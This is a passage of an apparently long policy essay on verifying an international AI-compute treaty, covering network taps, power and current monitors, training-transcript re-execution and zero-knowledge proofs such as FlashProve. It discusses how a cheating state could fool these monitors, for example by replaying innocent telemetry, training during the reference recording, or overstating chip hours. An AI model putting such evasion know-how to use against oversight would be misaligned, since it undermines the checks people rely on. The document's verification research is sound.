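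The state would also have to store everything the tap fingerprints. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, each chip produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and each token accounts for about 200 bytes of traffic. At that rate, the 20,000 chips in the running example would send out about 41 petabytes in 60 days, enough to fill about 2,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. A state that owns a $600 million cluster can afford the drives. But under Cankaya's rules, a state that fails to produce a batch fails the challenge, so an honest state would need at least two copies in case it lost a drive.

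### What edge taps miss

Network taps at the edge of a data centre make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out, but as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, they do not directly prevent the run. A state that can explain all its outgoing traffic has good evidence that no undeclared model left the building, but one could still be inside.

Taps further inside the network would help. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap at one level of the internal network records traffic at that level and traffic heading to higher levels, but can miss anything below. For example, taps on the cables between racks miss traffic between chips in the same rack. The cables that link chips during training also carry far more data than those at the network's edge, so the taps would probably have to record random samples.

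For chips used only for inference, Cankaya suggests putting taps around groups of a few hundred. A training run spread over several groups would have to send data through the taps. In the running example, though, about 480 chips are enough for a forbidden run, so such a run might fit inside one large group.

This evidence also depends on the tapped cables being the only way for data to leave the building. Harack and colleagues note that smaller transmitters are easier to hide, which makes this harder to show. Cankaya would have the body install sensors for radio and sound, and have cameras or guards monitor everyone who enters. The accused state would thus also have to prove that no other channel exists, although only for a single building.

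Even an honest state will sometimes fail a check. A fingerprint may not match because of cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a software error. Cankaya warns that the agreement would quickly collapse if the body treated every fault as a violation, but a cheat could exploit a body that excused them all. The two sides would have to test the system to learn its usual faults and agree beforehand on how to investigate the rest, a procedure Cankaya leaves open.

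### Testing the memory

While a run is in progress, the half-trained model has to be stored somewhere. The verification body can check whether a machine is holding it by filling all of the machine's memory with random numbers and then asking for some of them back at unpredictable positions. If the machine had kept anything else in that space, some of the numbers would be missing, and it would have to fetch them from another machine. That takes 10 to 20 times as long as reading its own memory, which takes about 100 billionths of a second.

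Filling the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their internal drives takes hours, so the body could run the test only occasionally. But the test would make the taps more useful, because a state that wanted to continue a secret run afterward would first have to move the half-trained model out past a tap. Cankaya treats the test as optional and knows of no demonstration that timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

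### Total power

A power meter is cheaper to install than a tap, and every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared computing would remain possible if the verification body had a perfect meter that nobody could tamper with. They start from a simple relation:

**energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead**

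Overhead covers cooling and the energy the chips use when they are not calculating. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the numbers themselves and the chip's voltage, and a meter outside the chip measures none of these. The body therefore cannot work out the number of operations from the reading, which is consistent with very different amounts of work.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the range on Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100. They express the undeclared work that a meter cannot rule out as a share of what the machine could do at top speed. In the running example, top speed over 60 days would give about 10²⁶ operations. Applying their percentages to that cluster gives a rough idea of the problem:

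| What the body has | Undeclared work it cannot rule out | Equivalent in forbidden runs of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings only, theoretical worst case | 116% of top-speed capacity | About 120 |
| Power readings only, schedule based on measurements | At least 41% | About 40 |
| Power readings plus the strictest extra checks | 5.9% | About 6 |

The first figure exceeds 100% because undeclared work could use a faster number format than the declared work. To reach the last figure, the body has to know much more, which it learns partly by re-running the declared work under the conditions it observed. Even then, the state could not use its electricity readings to refute an accusation about a single run near the limit.

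A meter would give stronger evidence about chips that the state says were idle than about chips it says were working. In Kimpson and colleagues' formula, most of the uncertainty comes from the declared work, because nobody knows exactly how much energy it should have used. If there was no declared work, only the smaller uncertainty about overhead remains. An honest state could therefore use meter readings to support its claim that 7% of its capacity was unused.

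### The pattern of the current

The current also changes from moment to moment, and training produces a recognisable pattern. The chip first runs the model on some examples, then works backwards to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. This last step depends mostly on memory speed, so the chip draws less power for a moment. Inference does not include the last two steps.

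Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded this rhythm with a Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around a power cable and detects changes in the current by their magnetic field. They made 930 five-second recordings of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including idling. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. A laboratory whose physics simulation was mistaken for AI training could use such evidence if the result holds for its own programs and chips.

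Reading the counters that Nvidia chips already keep would be easier than using a coil, but the state could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of these counters, including temperature, memory use and power, which they read once a second without access to code, weights or data. But unlike a coil that belongs to the verification body, the counters are read by the state's own software, which Gargiulo and Kulp point out could replay the readings from an innocent job while a forbidden one was running.

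Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to do without such examples, since a verification body can never collect them for every forbidden job. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 while it was idle, training or running a finished model. He then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, which in this experiment was idling and running a finished model. The statistical model flagged anything that looked different.

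The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording (windows) that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. He also ran the model as a continuous monitor while the chip switched between declared inference and hidden training. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of purely declared work.

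These impressive results suggest that a state could show that a chip did only inference without revealing its code. However, they come from one chip, and the declared inference used only one AI model, whereas a working data centre runs many models and changes them often.

The MIRI draft allows smaller training runs, so a state's chips may show the rhythm of training for lawful reasons. Kimpson's monitor can detect training, but it cannot distinguish a run of 10²¹ operations from one of 10²⁵. A coil would therefore be most useful at sites where the accused state says it does no training at all.

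### A bad reference recording

The monitor learns from a recording of permitted work, so its reliability depends on that recording. Kimpson tested what happens when the recording is wrong and found two kinds of failure.

The monitor can raise false alarms if the reference recording leaves out a normal activity. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip stood idle. If an honest state installed a new model or updated its software after making the recording, its lawful work might set off the alarm in the same way.

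If the operator secretly trains a model during the reference recording, the monitor will treat the rhythm of training as part of permitted work. It will then raise no alarm over either hidden training or declared work. From the readings alone, the verification body cannot tell this monitor from a good one at an honest site. An innocent state's clean record is therefore weak evidence unless the state can also show how it made the reference.

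Kimpson's remedy is a positive control, in which the body runs known training on the chip and checks that the alarm goes off. An honest state has good reason to ask for this test and to have inspectors present while it makes the reference recording.

### Thousands of false alarms

If the rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours held for each of the 20,000 chips in the running example, the cluster would raise about 2,300 false alarms an hour, or 3.3 million over the 60 days. Because this estimate extrapolates from a single alarm on a single chip, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to about 12,700 an hour. Even at 60 an hour, nobody could investigate every alarm, and an accuser could always find some during the weeks in question.

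The body would do better to add up the time chips spent in alarm. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, all 3.3 million would come to about 9,100 chip-hours, far fewer than the 139,000 or more a forbidden run would need. On these figures, an innocent state could show that its alarms, though numerous, were too short in total to contain a run.

That calculation assumes the false alarms are short and scattered. A software update could instead set off alarms across the whole cluster at once, and after seven hours they would have lasted as long as a forbidden run. The state would need to announce updates in advance and make a new reference recording each time, with the same precautions as before.

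### What engineers have built

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in August, described a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Amodo Design, a company in this field, hosted the H200 and coil for both experiments on the pattern of the current, and it offers such instrumented chips to outside researchers. It has also compared the reliability and delay of different kinds of network tap, and run a first test of wiping a machine's memory. It is now investigating whether optical splitters can work on the fastest cables inside a data centre, which would decide how soon anyone could record the traffic between chips.

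Nobody has yet combined these parts into one system and let experts attack it. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, surveyed the tools in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, posted on LessWrong on 1 December, and concluded that they are not ready to deploy. He thinks that until they are, a treaty that paused training would probably mean shutting data centres down.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the $600 million cluster, 1% would be $300 a chip to cover the taps, any coils and meters, and the cameras.

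### What the recordings reveal

A network tap reveals relatively little, because the verification body receives only fingerprints. The number of fingerprints could still show how busy a site is, unless the tap sends them at a constant rate.

A coil is riskier for the state. Its recordings can show when a job started and stopped, and whether it was training, inference or something else. Even that might reveal too much at a weapons laboratory. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover the design of AI models, their weights and even users' text. The recordings could therefore help a rival copy the state's model.

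Less detailed recordings might reduce the risk. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, so the body may not need the fine detail. A spy could still learn something from the remaining readings, however.

The state could protect the current recordings the same way it protects the traffic, by keeping them in the building and sending out only their fingerprints. The monitor would run on site and send the body only alarms. Cankaya proposes this rule for the sensors that check for radio signals. The state would then have to open a recording only after an alarm, but with thousands of alarms an hour, it would soon have to open a great many.

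## Training records re-run by neutral experts

A coil around a power cable may show that a chip was training, but not whether the run exceeded the limit. Checking that requires examining the training itself. Training is arithmetic, so anyone who starts from the same numbers and follows the same steps should get the same result. An accused state can therefore ask neutral experts to repeat parts of its declared work and compare their results with what it recorded at the time. Technical papers call this re-execution.

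### What the record holds

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls the full record a training transcript. It includes the training code and its settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. It also includes the random seed, a short number from which a program generates all its seemingly random choices, so anyone with the seed can reproduce those choices. The rest of the transcript consists of the batches of training data, in the order the model processed them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained model saved at intervals.

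A checkpoint needs to contain the weights and, for most training programs, running averages of the recent adjustments to them. The program uses these averages to calculate the next adjustment, so without them the experts could not resume the training where it left off.

To check one stretch of a run, the experts load a checkpoint, train on the batches that came next, and compare the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they check a random selection of stretches.

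### From stolen models to treaties

The method began as a way to settle disputes over ownership. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a developer proves that a model is its own by producing the training transcript. A thief who copied only the finished model would not have one. The judge re-runs a few stretches and accepts each one if

**distance between the recorded weights and the re-run weights < tolerance**

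Each set of weights gives the coordinates of a point, and the distance is how far apart the two points are. The tolerance allows for small differences between machines.

Shavit adapted the idea to treaties, where the task is harder. Unlike a thief, a guilty state has the true transcript and wants to replace it with a harmless one that appears to lead to the same weights. The state might even use more computing for the forgery than it used for the training. A good scheme must therefore accept nearly every true transcript and ensure that a convincing false one would take an impractical amount of computing to produce. Shavit left open how to guarantee that forgery would require so much computing, and forged records have passed some early schemes.

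Some rules would make forgery harder. Shavit suggests that the state commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it cannot yet know what weights will result. Each new model would also have to start from random weights generated from a short seed. Otherwise, a state could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. The MIRI draft would need an exception to this rule because it allows further training of existing models. For those models, the state would have to show where the starting weights came from.

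*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, adds a test of the model's memory. A model tends to do better on examples it has just been trained on, so the experts can test whether each checkpoint does better on the data that, according to the records, came right before it.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its own attempts as it trains, so the state cannot commit to that data in advance. Shavit saw no obvious way around this. The state could commit to each batch of attempts as the model produces it, but the experts would then have to re-run the generation as well as the training.

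The same approach works for other jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest checking declared inference by sending a random sample of the recorded questions to the model again. For a physics simulation, the experts would re-run the calculation between two saved points. For a program that screens thousands of possible drugs, they would repeat the analysis of a few. A state could therefore have much of its chips' work checked if it were willing to hand over the programs.

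*SciCheck* (November 2026) applied the method to scientists who want to prove that they carried out the training they report. The scientist divides the run into stretches of a fixed number of steps and records the starting checkpoint, the list of data batches and the final weights for each. After each epoch, or full pass through the data, the scientist combines the fingerprints of all the stretches into one and publishes it on a shared ledger. The checker then re-runs stretches selected by a random number that did not exist before publication, such as the fingerprint of the ledger's next block, so the scientist cannot know in advance which stretches will be checked.

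### How many stretches to check

If a share *f* of the record is false and the experts check *k* stretches at random, the chance that they catch at least one false stretch is

**1 − (1 − f)ᵏ**

Each check misses the false part with probability 1 − *f*, so *k* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. In the running example, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations takes up 2.4% of the 60-day capacity. If the state falsely described all of that work, 100 checks would have about a 91% chance of catching it, and 190 checks about a 99% chance.

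| Size of the falsely described run | Share of the record | Chance of catching it with 100 checks | Checks needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.24% | 21% | About 1,900 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.4% | 91% | 190 |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 7.2% | 99.9% | 62 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of the record that is false, not on the record's size. A state with ten times as many chips would need no more checks to rule out a false share of 2.4%, but that share would represent ten times as much computing.

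The time and storage needed for checks depend on how often the state saves a checkpoint. Suppose the declared work includes a lawful training run of 5 × 10²³ operations, each checkpoint takes up one terabyte, and the experts have 64 H100s running at 40% utilisation. With 1,000 checkpoints, the state fills 50 drives of 20 terabytes each, and re-running the training between two consecutive checkpoints takes over five hours. A hundred such checks would take about 23 days. With 10,000 checkpoints, the state needs 500 drives, but a hundred checks take just over two days.

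*SciCheck* reduces storage by drawing the sample after every epoch, or full pass through the training data. The scientist then deletes all but the chosen stretches. Large language models often go through most of their data only once, so a treaty would have to use shorter periods, such as a day. Early deletion also limits an innocent state's defence. If an accusation came six months later and concerned one particular week, the experts could re-run only the few stretches from that week that had already been selected.

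The formula holds only if the state committed to its record before the draw, each stretch's chance of being drawn was proportional to the computing it used, and a false stretch always fails when the experts re-run it. If a false stretch failed only half the time, 100 checks would have a 70% chance of catching the run of 10²⁴, instead of 91%.

It also assumes that the falsehood is confined to particular stretches. Suppose instead that a state described all its declared jobs truthfully but overstated the chip time of each by about 2.5%. Every stretch would match when the experts re-ran it, and the overstated hours would still add up to enough for a forbidden run. The experts could time their re-runs on the same type of chip, but they would have to know the original job's expected speed to within a percentage point or two. Utilisation, the weakest number in the 60-day account, would again limit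 how much the state could prove.

### Runs that nobody recorded

Passing every check does not show that the state declared every run. In the earlier example of fifty-one jobs, the experts could re-run all fifty declared jobs from beginning to end and find no fault, because the forbidden one was never in the record. In the formula, *f* is then zero, so no number of checks will find the forbidden job.

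Shavit proposes starting with fingerprints of the chips' memory, like those in the black-box design. The state would have to produce a transcript that explains every fingerprint the inspectors find. In Shavit's example, each chip leaves one fingerprint every ten days on average. A forbidden run on 480 chips over 60 days would therefore leave about 2,900 fingerprints, and the state would have no innocent transcript to match them.

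The state can explain every fingerprint only if it keeps transcripts for small training runs as well as large ones, because a fragment of a model does not show how long its training lasted. The chips also need trustworthy software that saves the copies. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing something unrelated, such as modelling the climate, so he would exempt some chips for now. The evidence would then cover only the chips the state had let the body monitor.

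The fingerprints from Cankaya's network taps could serve the same purpose on older chips, because the state does not choose which fingerprints it has to explain. A training run that never sent data past a tap would still leave no fingerprint.

### Why an honest re-run may not match

A chip keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

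AI chips add up thousands of numbers at a time by splitting each sum into pieces. The split depends on the model of chip, the software version, the number of chips sharing the work and the number of requests they process together. Some programs add the pieces in whatever order they finish, so even the same machine can give different totals for the same sum. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the small differences gradually grow.

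One remedy is to accept results that are close enough. *SciCheck* compares the mismatch between the re-run and the record with how far the weights moved during the stretch. If the training moved them by 10 units and the re-run ended 0.01 units from the recorded weights, the mismatch is 0.1%. But the two sides have to agree on the tolerance, which is difficult because a false record may pass if it is too wide and an honest one may fail if it is too narrow.

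Even a low failure rate would be a problem for an innocent state. If one honest stretch in 100 failed, there would be an 85% chance of at least one failure in 190 checks. To bring that chance below 5%, the failure rate would have to fall below about one in 3,700. The state would do better to agree in advance that the experts will re-run any failed stretch several times before reporting it. An accidental mismatch may disappear on another attempt, while a false description should keep failing.

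### The price of exact replay

The other remedy is to make the re-run match to the last digit. The state can run its jobs with software that always adds numbers in the same order. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that this slowed its own training runs by about 5%, and DeepSeek reports a minimal slowdown. In the running example, a 5% slowdown is equivalent to losing 1,000 of the 20,000 chips, or $30 million of hardware. This is within Cankaya's 10% ceiling for the cost of verification, but well above the 1% ideal.

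Cankaya argues that for inference, exact replay need not cost any performance. The state would avoid programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and it would log the conditions that affect rounding:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the chips divided the work
- the versions of all software
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

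Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. With this information, a program on a different type of machine can imitate the original chip's rounding, so the experts would not need a copy of every chip the state owns. This removes one of the difficulties Shavit foresaw in keeping a trusted cluster.

Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small model with 4 billion weights, using an emulator not built for speed. The experts could tolerate a slow emulator because they re-run only a small sample. It is less clear that the result carries over to a working data centre, where engineers write their own programs and change them often. Some people in the field do not expect exact replay to be possible there without overhead.

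Researchers also disagree over how much of a data centre's activity anyone could replay. Cankaya wants the experts to be able to recompute nearly all the traffic leaving a group of servers from the servers' recorded activity, since any part they can't explain could carry hidden data. But the cables also carry engineers' commands, file transfers and messages between the programs that schedule jobs. Each encrypted connection also uses fresh random numbers, so the state would have to log those too. Cankaya asks other engineers how feasible this is and what compromises it would require.

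An accused state may not need its training run to be replayed exactly. If the dispute is over one run, the experts need to check that the transcript describes it closely enough to count its operations, and rounding differences do not affect that count. Exact replay matters more when the body also wants to be sure that no information left the building hidden in the last digits of a permitted answer.

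### What leaves the room

To re-run any training, the experts need the data, code and weights, which are the secrets the state wants to protect. Shavit proposes using a trusted cluster with no connection to the outside world. The state first gives the body only fingerprints of the transcript. Later it brings the transcript itself into the cluster, which checks that the fingerprints match, re-runs the chosen stretches and reports whether both steps succeeded. The same machines could count the operations and compare the total with the limit.

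If each check outputs only yes or no, 190 checks release at most 190 bits, which is about as much information as a phrase of 24 letters and too little to reconstruct a model. Engineers used the same idea in nuclear arms control when they built CIVET and TRIS, two systems that measure the radiation from a warhead behind a barrier and show inspectors only whether it passed.

Shavit assumes that both sides can trust the same chips. Cankaya doubts that rival governments ever will, because nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The alternative is to put at least three small clusters in the room, one trusted by the accused state, one by the verification body and one by a third party. Each cluster runs the same check on the same data. A result leaves the room only if all the clusters produce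 it, and both sides see exactly what leaves.

Even the body's own cluster may need fast chips that the body does not fully trust. Cankaya proposes that a very simple device give these chips the starting point and the data, but not the result that the state claims. The chips do the calculation, and the device compares their answer with the claimed result. A tampered chip could not just return the claimed result, because it would not have received it.

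A hostile device could still send a signal by failing on purpose. If the body's cluster gives a wrong answer, the clusters disagree and no result leaves the room, which gives an observer one bit of information. Cankaya would limit how many such faults the two sides tolerate before they investigate. One bit wouldn't help anyone copy a model's weights, but it might be valuable if it answered a well-chosen question, such as whether the state uses a certain training method. The state should therefore insist on approving every program that the clusters run. This conflicts with Shavit's idea that the body should keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in nuclear inspections. The body could show the state a test after the state had committed to its transcript but before running the test, but each test would then surprise a state only once.

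Afterwards, the state would want to make sure none of its data left with the equipment. Drives keep data without power, and traces can survive erasure, so the two sides could destroy the drives on the spot. A cautious government might want the chips destroyed as well. Replacing 64 H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $2 million, so it would be cheaper to leave them locked in the room for the next check.

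Cankaya would put the room inside the accused state's own data centre, so that not even encrypted secrets leave the site. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard than one in every data centre, but the state would have to transport its most valuable files to them.

These precautions limit what leaves the room, but the operator still has to bring its secrets into it. Scher and Thiergart write that partial re-running can verify almost any property of a training run because the operator hands over the entire transcript. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, from March 2026, adds that because this material may be sensitive or secret, methods that do not expose the code, weights or training data are helpful. A government might accept the risk for a company's language model, but it would probably refuse to put a weapons simulation's program and saved state into a room that also contains foreign hardware.

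### Permitted inference or limited training

The state would have an easier task if its chips had done no training. It could then give the verification body the fingerprints of a few permitted models and show that all its declared work consisted of running them. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes this from training verification, in which the state shows that its training stayed within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations.

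Inference is simpler to re-run than training. Each answer depends on a fixed model and the input text, and even a million tokens of text take up only a few megabytes. The experts need the finished weights but no training code or data. A matching result shows that the declared program produced the recorded output, but someone still has to decide whether that program was training a model. Training would be hard to disguise as inference if every job had to use a model from a permitted list and a few megabytes of text. To continue a training run, the chips would have to load the half-trained model, which takes up two terabytes if it has a trillion 16-bit weights.

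The limit on operations also stops mattering at such a site, because any training there would be a violation. The body no longer has to determine whether a run used 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations or 1.1 × 10²⁴.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which humanity delays AI smarter than people in every way until 2040. According to Lui, its verification plan starts with inference only and adds verified training later. David (in Somerville) says verification tools would let data centres turn back on after a pause in training. Running existing models is the simplest activity to allow again, so starting with inference makes sense for governments in a hurry. *Plan A* also makes all AI research public, so a state in that future would have fewer training methods to hide when its training was verified.

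Partial measures might be enough to delay a cheat. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that wiping the chips' memory every few minutes would probably make training infeasible with today's algorithms. So would recomputing outputs precisely enough to reduce the capacity for hidden messages to below 0.01%. The essay's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way around such measures, unless AI sped up their research. Wiping memory that often is still some way off, since each wipe would take tens of minutes. These measures would also help an accused state less than they would help its accuser, because they could show that secret training would have been very difficult, but the state has to show that it did not happen.

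Inference at one site can also contribute to training at another. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model trains on attempts generated by inference. A site that only ran inference could therefore have supplied a secret training site, even if its records were perfect. Dean and Larsen want companies to log whether the output of each inference job later feeds into training. In their hypothetical disclosure, 2% of all computing produces answers for customers that the company then trains on. Re-running those jobs would confirm the answers but not how they were later used.

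Lui accepts that inference-only verification is useful and that verifying training is arguably harder, but warns against devoting most of the technical work and political effort to inference alone, because verifying training would allow some of it to continue. Governments may refuse an agreement that stops all training. Dean and Larsen's own proposal, for instance, would cut the share of a company's computing that goes to making models more capable from 66% to 20%, and some of that 20% would still be training.

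The MIRI draft also permits some training, so a state bound by it would need both kinds of evidence. Separating training from inference could make this easier. If the state in the running example did all its lawful training on 400 chips and kept the other 19,600 for inference, the training site would need about 72 days to reach 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation, so it could not have completed a forbidden run within the 60 days, regardless of its records. The state would still have to show that no such run had started earlier or continued afterwards, and that none of the other 19,600 chips had contributed.

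## Cryptographic proofs about workloads

A zero-knowledge proof could let the accused state keep its weights, code and data at home, whereas re-running its training requires bringing them into a room that also contains foreign hardware. The proof convinces the verification body that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that such proofs are possible for any statement a computer can check, but producing one usually takes far more computing than the original workload.

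### A map in three colours

Suppose the state claims it can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, but it wants to keep the colouring secret. It swaps the colours at random, for instance turning all the red countries blue. Then it writes each country's colour on a card and seals it in an envelope. The verification body picks one border, and the state opens the envelopes for the countries on either side. If the colours match, the state has lied. If they differ, the state swaps the colours again, seals new envelopes and lets the body pick another border.

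If the state has no valid colouring, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, the body has at least a 1% chance of picking that border in each round. A lying state would get through 1,000 rounds undetected at most about once in 23,000 attempts. The body learns nothing about the colouring, because in each round it sees only two different colours chosen at random, which it could have made up itself.

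In a computer, commitments replace the envelopes. One could in principle translate any computation into such a map, but the map would be enormous, so practical systems use algebra instead.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements for such a system. An honest prover must always be able to produce a proof that passes, and a false statement must have only a negligible chance of passing. The checker must learn nothing except that the statement is true. The proof should also be short and quick to check compared with the original computation, so that the verification body does not need a cluster as large as the state's.

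### What the state would prove about a training run

For an accused state, the statement would be:

**the committed code and data, run as specified, gave this committed model with fewer than N operations**

The body sees the fingerprints and the number N, while the code, the data, the weights and every intermediate result stay with the state. *ZKBoost* (2026) states the guarantee formally for a simpler kind of model built from decision trees. Anyone who can produce a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the stated training method produces from it, and the proof reveals nothing about either beyond their commitments.

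The state commits to its code, data and starting weights, trains the model, and then turns the whole computation into equations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this conversion. Multiplying two grids of numbers, which is most of what an AI chip does, becomes a long list of multiplications and additions. Functions that are hard to write this way, such as exponentials, go into a table that lists every valid input with its output. The state then proves that each pair it used appears in the table.

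Most of the equations are long sums, which the body can check without adding up the terms. A method called sumcheck halves the number of terms in each round, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the state sends a short formula and the body tests it at a random point. A false formula differs from the true one almost everywhere, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. With billions of points to choose from, the body is almost certain to pick one where the formulas differ.

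The state can avoid this exchange of messages by taking the "random" points from a hash of everything it has written so far. It cannot steer the hash towards a convenient answer. This produces a file that anyone can check.

A valid file shows the body that the statement is true for the committed model. It may also reveal the model's architecture, because in many proof systems the equations follow the arrangement of the model's layers. Baker and colleagues considered this loss of secrecy a drawback of the method.

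The statement also leaves some computing out of N. If the starting weights came from a secret earlier run, or a forbidden model generated the training data, the proof would still pass. The treaty would therefore have to require random starting weights, as Shavit proposed, or a proof for each earlier stage.

### Fifteen minutes for one step

Garg and colleagues defined the zero-knowledge proof of training in 2023 and measured which parts used the most resources, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Early practical systems could handle little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical formula. In 2024 a system called Kaizen could handle VGG-11, a network that recognises images. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step, and a full training run has many thousands of steps.

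Proofs for language models came later, and they cover less of the training. VeriLoRA proves a step of fine-tuning in which only a small add-on to the model changes and the billions of other weights stay fixed. Apart from Kaizen's, the costs below come from Xia and colleagues, who warn that they are not directly comparable, because the hardware, security levels and lengths of text differ:

| System | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
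|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step of an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |
| zkLLM | One pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step of a model with 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step |
| zkLLMPoT | The score of a 13-billion-weight model on 512 tokens of text | 131 seconds, for the main operations only |

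In the running example, a lawful training run of 5 × 10²³ operations would occupy the 20,000 chips for about 17 hours. If the proof took 1,000 times as long, the whole cluster would need nearly two years to produce it. Baker and colleagues estimated a factor of about 500,000 for full training, at which the proof would take almost 1,000 years.

Proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for short, rounded numbers, while the proofs use exact whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The state also has to account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, these results take up about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, so the program has to work through the model one layer at a time. Special hardware could help, but Xia and colleagues find that speeding up one part tends to make another part the bottleneck. Only three of the 20 designs they reviewed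 had been tried on AI models.

Some systems need less computation because they prove less. With zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long training took, because the proof doesn't cover training. For the same reason, the proof is little use against an accusation about training operations. A guilty state could commit to a weak model, truthfully prove its poor score, and hide the strong one.

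ZkAudit, an earlier system, is closer to what an accused state needs. The developer first proves that its committed weights came from training on its committed data. Auditors can then ask questions about either, and the developer answers each with a new proof. The verification body could therefore ask questions that nobody had thought of before the accusation, but the state would still have to do the computation needed to prove the training.

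### FlashProve

The computation needed for proofs of inference has fallen greatly this year. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best of them as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which takes roughly 70 to 95 times the chip time of ordinary inference.

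FlashProve shows that a particular model produced a particular reply. The model's owner first commits to its weights, which takes about 39 minutes. This commitment covers about 16 million requests, and the owner can prove replies in batches after the model has given them. The proof reveals nothing about the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could become one tool for checking compliance with rules that slow AI development. One possible use is to confirm that chips are serving a model and not training one (Razzaq 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

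The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. A single H100 proved about 110 tokens a second. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. FlashProve used about 72 times the chip time of a standard inference program across the test runs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

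The cost to an accused state depends on how much of its work it proves:

**share of capacity needed = share of work proved × overhead**

If the cluster in the running example did only inference and the state proved 0.1% of that work, the proofs would take 7% to 9.5% of the cluster's capacity, or 1,400 to 1,900 chips worth $42 million to $57 million. This is just within Cankaya's 10% ceiling for verification. To meet the 1% ideal, the state could prove little more than 0.01% of its work.

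The state may not need to prove even that much. As with re-execution, if 2.4% of the record were false, 190 random checks would have a 99% chance of exposing it, however long the record. One H100 could produce 190 proofs of 1,024 tokens each, FlashProve's current maximum, in about half an hour. Detecting a false share of 0.24% with the same probability would take about five hours.

These figures apply only to inference. At VeriLoRA's rate, a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as the training it covers, so proving 0.1% of a cluster's training would take as much computing as all of the training.

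Even for inference, a valid proof shows only that the permitted model gives the recorded reply. It does not show which chips produced the reply or how long they took. Every proof would still pass if a state served its customers with 19,000 chips, said that it needed 20,000, and used the other 1,000 for training.

A treaty body would also need to trust the software. FlashProve's developers wrote its main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. A fast checking program for daily use and a slow one in Lean gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. A guilty state might be able to use a mismatch to forge a proof, and an accuser could use one to cast doubt on an honest state's proofs.

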